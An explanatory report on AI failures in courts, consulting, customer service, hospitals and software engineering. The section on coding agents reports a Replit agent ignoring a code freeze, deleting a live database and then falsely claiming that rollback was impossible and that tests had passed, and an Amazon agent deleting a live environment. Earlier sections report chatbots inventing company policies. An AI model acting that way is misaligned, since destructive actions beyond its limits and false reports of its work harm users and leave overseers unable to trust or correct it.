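0.55 × 0.844 / (2 × 0.844 − 0.55) ≈ 41%

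About three in five flags were therefore wrong, even though a quarter of the citations in the test were faulty. In an ordinary brief, where errors are presumably much rarer, an even larger share of flags would be wrong.

Checking that a case exists is much easier than checking that it supports an argument. Anyone with access to a good database can type in the citation and see whether the right case appears. Some people who represent themselves don't have that access, and GPT-5 also failed on some citations because it couldn't get the relevant pages.

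### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin's database contained 149 decisions in June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today (2025). It contained 1,455 on 17 May 2026, later reached 1,600, according to The Straits Times, and reportedly reached 2,184 by 10 October. Fortune (2026) reports a rise from two or three cases a month to about five a day.

The database normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that somebody relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although Charlotin makes a few exceptions where a judge discussed suspected AI use without confirming it. The database leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed, that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about them, or that people invented without AI. It also depends partly on volunteers to send in cases.

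Invented cases are the most common problem. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents, of 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were citations to non-existent cases, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. The last two kinds are harder to notice because anyone who looks up the case will find it, so their true share may be higher.

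### Who filed them

People without lawyers account for most of the American cases, 60% according to LawDistrict. In *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn found 160 such cases in the database in October 2025, compared with 114 involving lawyers.

Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, then looked up the lawyers. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 90% were either lawyers working alone (65) or firms with 2 to 25 lawyers (51). Lawyers for plaintiffs were responsible in 56% of the cases and lawyers for defendants in 31%. Only 34 of the 114 cases named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT.

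These are shares of known failures, so they don't show who fails most often. Most American law firms are small, and small firms would dominate the list even if firms of every size made mistakes at the same rate. ChatGPT may likewise lead because more lawyers use it. Still, there is good reason to suspect that small firms make mistakes more often, because a lawyer working alone has no junior colleague to check citations and may not be able to afford a commercial database.

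Pfefferkorn excluded expert witnesses, including one in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a copyright case that music publishers brought against the maker of Claude. In 2025, an Anthropic data scientist cited a statistics article in written evidence under the wrong title and authors. The publishers' lawyers told the court that no such article existed. Anthropic's lawyers replied that the article was real, and that one of them had asked Claude to format the reference and had overlooked its mistakes. Claude had a link to the correct article but still got the details wrong. The judge struck out part of the evidence.

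Judges have made similar mistakes. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal court order in Mississippi that cited a non-existent appeal decision, quoted invented legislation and relied on statements from fictitious people. The district court said a law clerk had used AI and that the errors were clerical. In October 2026, an appeals court cancelled a later order in the case and sent the case to a different judge. It complained about the use of AI and also accused the district court of manipulating the law. A false citation in an order is more dangerous than one in a brief because a court can enforce the order, and others may treat it as a reliable statement of the law.

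### Why the count can rise while the error rate falls

The number of decisions in the database depends on how many documents people write with AI, what share of those documents contain inventions, and what share of the inventions courts notice and record. Only the second is an error rate. Suppose these three factors change as follows.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 10,000 | 200,000 |
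| Share containing an invented case | 10% | 4% |
| Filings containing an invented case | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Share that courts notice and record | 5% | 20% |
| Decisions in the database | 50 | 1,600 |

The database grows 32-fold even though the error rate falls by more than half. Courts have eight times as many bad filings to deal with, but the growth does not mean that the software has become less reliable.

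All three quantities have probably changed. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million American federal civil cases. People without lawyers started an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT's release and 6,423 afterwards, a rise of 55%. In two large categories of lawsuit, about 14% of the complaints they wrote without a court's standard form showed signs of AI drafting, after subtracting the share that the same test flagged in complaints from before ChatGPT. The test looks for patterns in the text, so it can't prove who used AI, and the timing of the rise in cases doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused it.

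A 55% rise in filings is also far too small to explain a nearly tenfold increase in the database in less than a year. It is more likely that people who would have gone to court anyway started using AI, and that judges and opponents paid closer attention. Charlotin has also built software to check references. In a Kansas case from January 2026, the court warned a man about AI without establishing whether his brief contained fabrications, and Charlotin notes that his software found at least two.

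*Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The total can still grow because it is cumulative and Charlotin can add older decisions when he learns of them. The fall is encouraging but, like the earlier rise, has more than one possible explanation. Filers may be checking their work more carefully, models may have improved, or judges may have stopped writing about a problem that no longer surprises them.

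### How often models invent cases

A controlled test avoids these difficulties because the researchers know how many citations the models produced. Liu and colleagues gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents, modelled on filings that had got people into trouble. Each version had once been the default on the free service, so the eight are a reasonable guide to what people without lawyers were using. The researchers then looked up more than 8,000 citations in two legal databases.

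GPT-3.5 invented about 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. That increase is too large to be plausibly explained by sampling error. The test covered only one company's free models, and newer ones have since appeared, so the result doesn't show that every newer model is worse.

The rates are also minimums, because a citation counted as invented only if the case didn't exist or the name and reference belonged to different cases. Citations of real cases that didn't support the claim were not counted.

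A small error rate per citation can mean a large error rate per document. The models produced about 11 citations per document on average. If each citation had an independent 6.57% chance of being fake, 53% of documents with 11 citations would contain at least one fake, compared with 13% at the 1.23% rate. The real shares are probably lower, because fake citations are likely to cluster in the same documents. A lawyer can face sanctions over a single fake case, so the rate per document is more useful to anyone deciding whether to file without checking.

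Newer models also included more citations per document and cited less famous cases. Courts had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's documents more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one version of GPT-4o. Obscure cases may suit an argument better, but fewer lawyers and judges will recognise a false one.

### Research tools that retrieve real cases

Legal publishers sell research tools that search the publishers' own collections before answering. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters said its method avoided hallucinations. Stanford researchers tested both companies' products in 2024. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2024) reports that the tools gave false or misleading answers to between 17% and 33% of questions.

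The researchers published their plan in advance, asked each tool more than 200 questions and marked the answers by hand. Some questions contained a false premise, to test whether the tool would correct it. An answer failed if it stated something untrue or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Lexis+ AI failed on about 17% of questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, which had no access to the publishers' collections, failed on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

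A third tool, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, also gave false answers to about 17% of the questions, but it gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60%. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately. Two tools with the same rate of false answers can therefore differ greatly in usefulness. Similarly, the model with the lowest hallucination rate measured by Artificial Analysis was a very small one that rarely answered.

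Thomson Reuters objected that an early version of the study had tested Ask Practical Law AI on questions that the company's Westlaw tool was designed to answer. The researchers said the company had refused them access to that tool, and they added it to the study once they had access. Thomson Reuters also said that about 90% of answers were accurate in its own tests, which were based on how customers used the product. LexisNexis replied that its promise covered the citations it linked to, not every statement in an answer.

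Both replies could be accurate without contradicting the study. A citation can lead to a real case that doesn't support the answer, so LexisNexis could keep its promise while its tool still misled a lawyer. Deliberately hard questions should also produce more errors than everyday ones. But Thomson Reuters chose the questions and marked the answers in its own test, and the result still implies that about one answer in ten was inaccurate. The independent test is better evidence that these tools made serious mistakes, but neither test shows how often a typical customer encountered one.

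The products have changed since 2024. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published results for three newer legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and for ChatGPT with web search. LLRX reports that the legal tools were 78–81% accurate, ChatGPT 80% and a comparison group of lawyers 69%. Vals did not test Lexis+ AI or Westlaw, so these results don't show whether either has improved.

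Access to real cases seems to reduce fabrication. In a randomised trial with 127 law students, those who used a tool that retrieves legal documents fabricated about as much as those who worked without AI, according to LLRX. Students who used o1-preview, an OpenAI model without retrieval, produced better analysis but introduced fabrications. Both groups worked much faster than the students without AI.

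Lawyers who use specialist AI products can still get into trouble. *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (Berman, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025.

Before the retrieval tools were available, Dahl and colleagues tested general-purpose models on more than 800,000 legal questions. Their results look very different from those of Liu and colleagues, even for similar models.

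| Study | System | Counted out of | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues | GPT-3.5, 2023 | Legal questions | 69% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Citations in drafted documents | About 25% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Citations in drafted documents | 6.57% |
| Magesh and Surani | Lexis+ AI and Westlaw, 2024 | Answers | 17% and 33% |
| Vals AI | Three legal tools, 2025 | Answers | 19–22% |

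GPT-3.5 had an error rate of 69% in the first study and about 25% in the second. In the first, the researchers chose the cases, including obscure ones that a model had little chance of knowing. In the second, the model supplied the cases itself, and most were famous. The definition of an error also differed. A model may therefore invent few cases when a lawyer asks for "some cases on negligence", but be wrong most of the time about a particular case in a local court.

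### Deloitte's reports for two governments

Consultants' reports have no opposing lawyer to check them. In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report that it had paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to write. Officials had hired the firm to find faults in an automated system that penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or other obligations.

Chris Rudge, who studies welfare and health law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited one of his colleagues with a book she had never written, with a title outside her field. He also found references to other work that didn't exist, a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and an error in the judge's name. The judgment was about Robodebt, an earlier Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts by averaging people's income, much as Michigan's system did.

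The department published a corrected version in October 2025, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o for part of the work. The list of references shrank from 141 to 127. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed, and Deloitte did not publicly say that AI had caused the errors.

The corrections did not reassure Rudge. Deloitte had replaced some single false references with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not come from any particular source. Correcting a title is enough when an analyst has read the study and misprinted its name. But if a model wrote the claim first and then attached a plausible title, a real reference added later may support the claim without having been its basis, and someone would have to check the argument again from the beginning.

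A month later, The Independent, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, found at least four false citations in a health staffing plan that Deloitte had written for that Canadian province. The plan ran to 526 pages and cost nearly C$1.6 million. It credited a nursing researcher, Gail Tomblin Murphy, with a paper that didn't exist and listed co-authors she had never worked with. Deloitte used the false citations to support claims, including some about the costs and benefits of ways to recruit and keep staff.

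Deloitte Canada said it stood by its recommendations and would correct a small number of citations. It said it had used AI selectively to support a few research citations, not to write the report. Even if that is true, finding evidence for a claim is an important part of research. A false citation can make a weak recommendation look tested, and ministers deciding where to send nurses are unlikely to check the footnotes.

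In both cases, someone familiar with the research noticed references that looked wrong. Invented references could easily go unnoticed in reports on subjects with fewer experts, or if their titles were more plausible. An auditor could measure how common they are by picking a few hundred references at random from government reports, including some published before ChatGPT, and trying to locate each one.

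### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Customers are less able than judges or professors to check what they are told about a company's rules, because they usually have nowhere to look except the company's website. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but Air Canada didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for a partial refund but didn't get one.

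He had kept a screenshot, and an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline offered him a C$200 coupon. He refused it and took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

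Rivers found that the case met the requirements for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer. The chatbot's statement was false, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada's best argument was that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or how they would know which part to trust. In February 2024, he awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

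Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. It may have been a simple program set up with the wrong text, although many accounts treat the case as an early example of a language model inventing a policy. The tribunal's reasoning depended on who published the statement rather than how the software produced it. The decision doesn't bind other courts, even in British Columbia, but the argument that a company is responsible for its own website is likely to persuade many of them.

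Small awards give companies little reason to make chatbots accurate. Suppose a chatbot misinforms 5,000 customers a year, each loses C$650, and one in a thousand wins C$812 at a tribunal. The customers lose C$3.25 million in total, while the company pays about C$4,000 in awards. A company that counted only successful claims would record five of the 5,000 mistakes.

### Cursor's invented device limit

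Bad publicity can cost a company more than a tribunal ruling. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, found that switching between computers logged them out. One e-mailed the company and received a reply from "Sam", who said this was expected because, for security, each subscription covered only one device. Many programmers use more than one computer, and some announced online that they were cancelling their subscriptions.

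There was no such rule, and Sam was a chatbot. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised on the forum Hacker News and said customers could use as many machines as they liked. He said the company was investigating whether a recent change to its login security had caused the problem.

The false answer was convincing because it matched what was happening to customers. If they tested it by logging in on a second computer, the fault would have logged them out and so appeared to confirm the invented rule. The reply also gave Cursor's customers a reason to leave, when the company only needed to fix a fault.

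Cursor refunded the user who had complained and said it would label AI-written e-mail replies. A label would have told customers that Sam wasn't a person, but they would still have needed an accurate written policy, or an employee who knew the rules, to find out that the answer was wrong.

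## Hospital software: a sepsis alarm and automatic note-taking

A doctor who doubts a piece of software can examine the patient, whereas Cursor's customers couldn't check what the chatbot told them. Hospitals rely on doctors to make these checks when they adopt imperfect tools. The Epic Sepsis Model, a statistical model, can fail to warn staff that a patient is becoming dangerously ill with sepsis. An AI scribe, which uses a language model to write up a consultation, can add something to the notes that nobody said.

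### What the sepsis model predicts

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops.

Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals use, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each fact about a patient a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a risk. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* lists the model's inputs as demographic details, scans, laboratory results and medication. The software recalculates the risk every 15 minutes as a score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold.

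Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

### An independent test in Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.63. The paper's counts imply the following results at an alert threshold of 6.

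| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| Stays without sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| All stays | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was 12%. If staff had responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that they would have needed 109 evaluations per case if they had re-examined patients every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis that would develop within four hours.

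The absence of an alert was hardly reassuring either. About 5.4% of the patients without one had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

Doctors had also recognised many of the cases the model caught. Only 183 of its 843 correct alerts were for patients who did not receive antibiotics promptly. If an alert could have changed the treatment only in those cases, that is one in every 38 patients flagged.

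### Why Epic's figures looked better

Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan research, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments. It also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

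The timing matters because the original model used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the model's score jumps at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at three o'clock. The model would be credited with predicting sepsis nearly three hours early, even though the doctor already suspected it. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist who worked on a later study, suspected that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

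Distribution shift may also have contributed, since Michigan's patients differ from those at the hospitals whose data Epic used. The published figures aren't enough to determine how much of the gap came from the definition, the timing or the patients.

Epic replied that the Michigan study had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. This is true, but a higher threshold would have missed more than 67% of cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also said its system had helped save thousands of lives, and cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked it to 4% lower mortality among sepsis patients. The lower mortality could reflect other improvements in care.

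Later tests of the original model elsewhere mostly agreed with Michigan's. In two Houston emergency departments, the model caught 14.7% of cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes, so at least half of the correct alerts gave no advance notice. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an average AUC of 0.65. Almost all the variation between the results reflected real differences rather than chance, so an individual hospital could have learned little from even a good average.

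### The revised model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own patients, using a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Epic says 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

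*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. The original had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. When the researchers set each version to catch 60% of cases, 7–14% of the original's alerts were correct, compared with 13–26% of the new version's.

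| Health system | AUC, new version | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital can't safely copy another hospital's alert threshold. Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan. MetroHealth has the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts are correct than at Oregon, because sepsis is less than a third as common among MetroHealth's patients.

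The new version also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until blood count results are available. The researchers therefore excluded the 30% of Michigan's cases that met the criteria for sepsis before then. A setting that catches 60% of the remaining cases gives advance warning of only about 42% of all Michigan's cases.

The timing problem is much smaller in this version. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test (a blood test used to detect sepsis), the AUC fell by no more than 0.03. In the cases it caught, the model was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors. These results may slightly overstate the model's performance, because the alerts were live and could prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers then used to identify sepsis. The researchers found no rise in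 recorded sepsis after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests that this effect was small.

False alarms remain a serious problem. The results in the table count a stay as a success if the score passes the threshold at any time before sepsis begins, even days earlier. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* also evaluated each score separately, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences. By this second measure, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

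### Text invented during silence

A scribe uses speech-recognition software to turn the conversation into a transcript, then a language model to turn the transcript into a medical note. Either stage can introduce fabrications.

In the best-known study of the first stage, *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested an older system, OpenAI's Whisper. They ran 13,140 short recordings of 437 speakers through it in April and May 2023. The speakers told fairy tales, described pictures or talked about their lives. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

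Whisper added invented passages to its transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The recordings averaged about ten seconds, so this is roughly one invention for every 13 minutes of audio. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers looked for inventions by transcribing each recording twice and comparing the results, which misses any that appeared in both transcripts.

They judged 38% of the invented passages harmful, meaning that the text was violent, made false claims about people or appeared to come from a false authority. After one speaker mentioned a firefighter, Whisper added a worker "who sustained critical shock". After another described Cinderella dancing with the prince, it added "Thank you for watching!" None of these recordings was a medical consultation, and the 38% refers to the content of the text, not to injuries to speakers.

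Whisper invented text more often for people whose recordings contained more silence, which is typical of aphasia. It predicts likely text from sound, and when there is no speech to constrain it, it may continue with something plausible. Later experiments support this explanation. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found invented text in 40.3% of runs on audio without speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) measured 87% for a newer version, large-v3, on a different set of sounds. Adjusting the model's internal signals reduced this to 27% but made transcription of real speech slightly less accurate.

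The 87% applies only to clips in which nobody speaks. Consultations contain silences, such as when a doctor examines a patient, but a scribe may use different speech software or remove the silences first. Errors in the finished notes are therefore better evidence about scribes.

### Omissions and fabrications in medical notes

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied an AI scribe that 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, tried in July and August 2024. The doctors assessed 356 of the 7,545 draft notes and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if uncorrected.

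| Type of error | Notes affected | Rated 4 or 5 for possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted information | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Fabrication | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

The notes contained 142 errors, or about four for every ten notes, though 68% of the notes had no recorded problem. Omissions were the most common error, but fabrications were about twice as likely to be serious (22% against 11%). One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed. Another wrongly listed a patient as having diabetes. A scribe recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own.

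19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could have caused serious harm. The doctors had volunteered for the trial. They judged the notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they may have missed some omissions that a recording would have revealed.

Omissions were also the more common problem in several other tests. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) compared six scribes, and all six left something out. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) tested GPT-4, an older model, on summarising the records of 100 emergency visits. Of the summaries, 47% omitted something relevant and 42% contained a fabrication. The average potential harm was low, at 0.57 on a scale of 0 to 7.

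Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of 20 scribes that the Canadian province had approved for doctors to buy. Each had written up two simulated consultations. According to the political website Crooks and Liars (2026), 17 scribes missed details about mental health, 12 recorded something incorrectly and nine invented information. All 20 made at least one error. These figures count scribes rather than notes, so a scribe that erred in one note counts the same as one that erred in both.

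Human notes have errors too, so Ashok Reddy and colleagues compared them with notes by AI scribes. They gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, according to UW Medicine (2026). Raters who didn't know who or what had written each note preferred the human ones. The largest gap was for a patient with back pain, where the average scores out of 50 were 43.8 for people and 20.3 for scribes, according to The Hospitalist. Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult. Two included accented speech, one had background noise and in one the speakers wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The scribes' drafts were also scored unedited, whereas a doctor is supposed to correct a draft before signing it.

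### What doctors correct before signing

The Davis study measured how much doctors edited the notes, but not how many errors they corrected. The doctors changed a median of 9% of the words, and their individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A doctor might change many words for style and leave a wrong dose, or correct the dose by changing one word.

Of the 960 notes with editing data, 143 (14.9%) had no changes. If serious errors were as common in those as in the assessed drafts, about 0.8% of all notes, or 60 of the 7,545, went into patients' records unedited and with a serious error. The real number could be lower, since doctors may have left notes unedited because they were good, or higher, since edited notes can still contain errors.

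British family doctors report a similar range of habits in correcting their notes. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 who use scribes, and 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of their documentation. Some 41% said they corrected nearly all of their documentation, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. About half described the errors as minor or insignificant. These are the doctors' own estimates, so they leave out any errors the doctors missed.

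Some errors are much easier to notice than others. A Dutch-language scribe described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care), which any cardiologist would spot. After a patient described a history of cancer, the same scribe wrote "continue chemotherapy" as advice. That phrase is normal in a medical note, so only someone who remembered the conversation would know that the cardiologist hadn't said it.

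Omissions are even harder to catch because the note doesn't show what is missing, as Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety*. Doctors also can't correct a scribe's mistake if they have been misled in the same way. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers planted 20 interpreting errors in simulated consultations, and two scribes copied 11 and 12 of them into their notes. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would probably have recorded the same errors.

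### Whether patients came to harm

None of these studies links either tool to an injury or a death. The validations of the sepsis model compared its scores with diagnoses, and Wong and colleagues state that their 2026 study was not designed to measure effects on mortality. A missed prediction isn't necessarily a missed diagnosis, because doctors can recognise sepsis without an alert. The model could still do harm if staff took the absence of an alert as reassurance, or if false alarms led them to ignore true ones. Researchers could measure this by switching the alerts on in randomly chosen wards and comparing deaths and time to treatment with the other wards.

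The scribe studies rate the harm an error could cause, usually before anyone has corrected it. Ontario's minister responsible for procurement made a similar point about the auditor's findings, which came from tests rather than real appointments. But Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients* reports that about 5,000 doctors in the province were already using scribes.

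In England, errors by AI scribes have reached patients' records. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found wrong drugs and diagnoses. It also found 27 scribes in use, none of them regulated as a medical device. In one case, a scan showed "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the coating of the nerves, but the scribe recorded demyelination, which can be a sign of multiple sclerosis. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* reports that patients themselves caught such errors. Healthwatch's cases can't give an error rate, because there is no total number of notes to compare them with, and they leave out patients who never read their records.

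A false diagnosis in a note can also persist after the appointment, whereas the sepsis model calculates a new score after 15 minutes. Sorin and Klang describe how later notes, referrals, prescriptions and other AI tools may reuse what a doctor has signed. They recommend tracing errors from the original conversation through each of these uses to see whether anyone corrects them and whether they change the patient's care.

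## Coding agents that deleted live systems: Replit, Amazon and PocketOS

A coding agent writes software and runs commands, so it can act on its own mistake before anyone reviews it. Engineers normally keep the live system that customers use, called production, separate from the development and staging copies where they test changes. That separation failed on Replit's platform and at PocketOS, and agents deleted live databases. Amazon's two incidents are harder to judge because the company disputes much of what newspapers reported.

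### A database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin spent nine days building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from instructions in plain English. The app was for SaaStr, the business-software community he founded. He declared a code freeze, a period when nothing should change, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. On 18 July, he reported that the agent had deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

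SaaStr later explained that Replit had used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The agent ran destructive commands after some of its database queries came back empty. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and no setting stopped the agent from changing anything.

Lemkin discovered the deletion when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent to explain why, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The agent wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. But the rollback worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). Lemkin might have lost the data permanently if he had believed the agent.

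Replit's documentation already stated that a rollback covers database changes, according to The Stack. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", TechTarget reported. That explains why the agent lacked the right answer, but a better agent would have said that it didn't know. Replit's agent had also filled a database with 4,000 fictional people and, Lemkin said, claimed that tests had passed when they hadn't.

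Masad called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began separating development and live databases automatically and confined the agent to the development copy by default. It also gave the agent access to Replit's documentation, improved the restore function and promised a planning-only mode. These changes do more to fix the problem of the shared database than to enforce a freeze. On 20 July, Lemkin reported that the agent had broken another freeze seconds after he posted that nobody could enforce one.

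### Kiro and the deleted environment

In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported on a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a live system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and the change didn't need the second person's approval that Amazon would normally require.

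Amazon replied in a post on its website that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they are spending, and prompted no customer inquiries. The post doesn't describe the problem Kiro was trying to solve or how engineers restored the service.

Both sides accept that Cost Explorer failed in December, that engineers were using Kiro and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than intended. Amazon also says it has since made peer review compulsory for access to live systems, which is consistent with the report that nobody had to approve Kiro's change. Amazon does not confirm or deny in its post that Kiro deleted the environment. The two sides mostly disagree about whether the permissions or Kiro's plan was more to blame. Either narrower permissions or a better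 plan would have prevented the deletion.

They also disagree about scale. Amazon's post places the fault in one of its 39 regions worldwide, while its statement to The Decoder says one of two regions in mainland China. Both are accurate, but the first makes the outage sound much smaller. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) argues that the tool was down for Amazon's whole mainland China partition, the separate part of AWS that serves customers there.

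The Financial Times described a second outage, involving another Amazon tool. Amazon's post called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", though a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened in another part of Amazon.

### Advice from an outdated wiki

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week, including a six-hour outage that kept customers from paying or seeing prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report on a document prepared for an internal meeting. A draft listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back months, but someone removed the phrase before the meeting. Whoever removed it may have been trying to hide the cause or correcting a mistake.

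Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon didn't say whether this was the six-hour outage.
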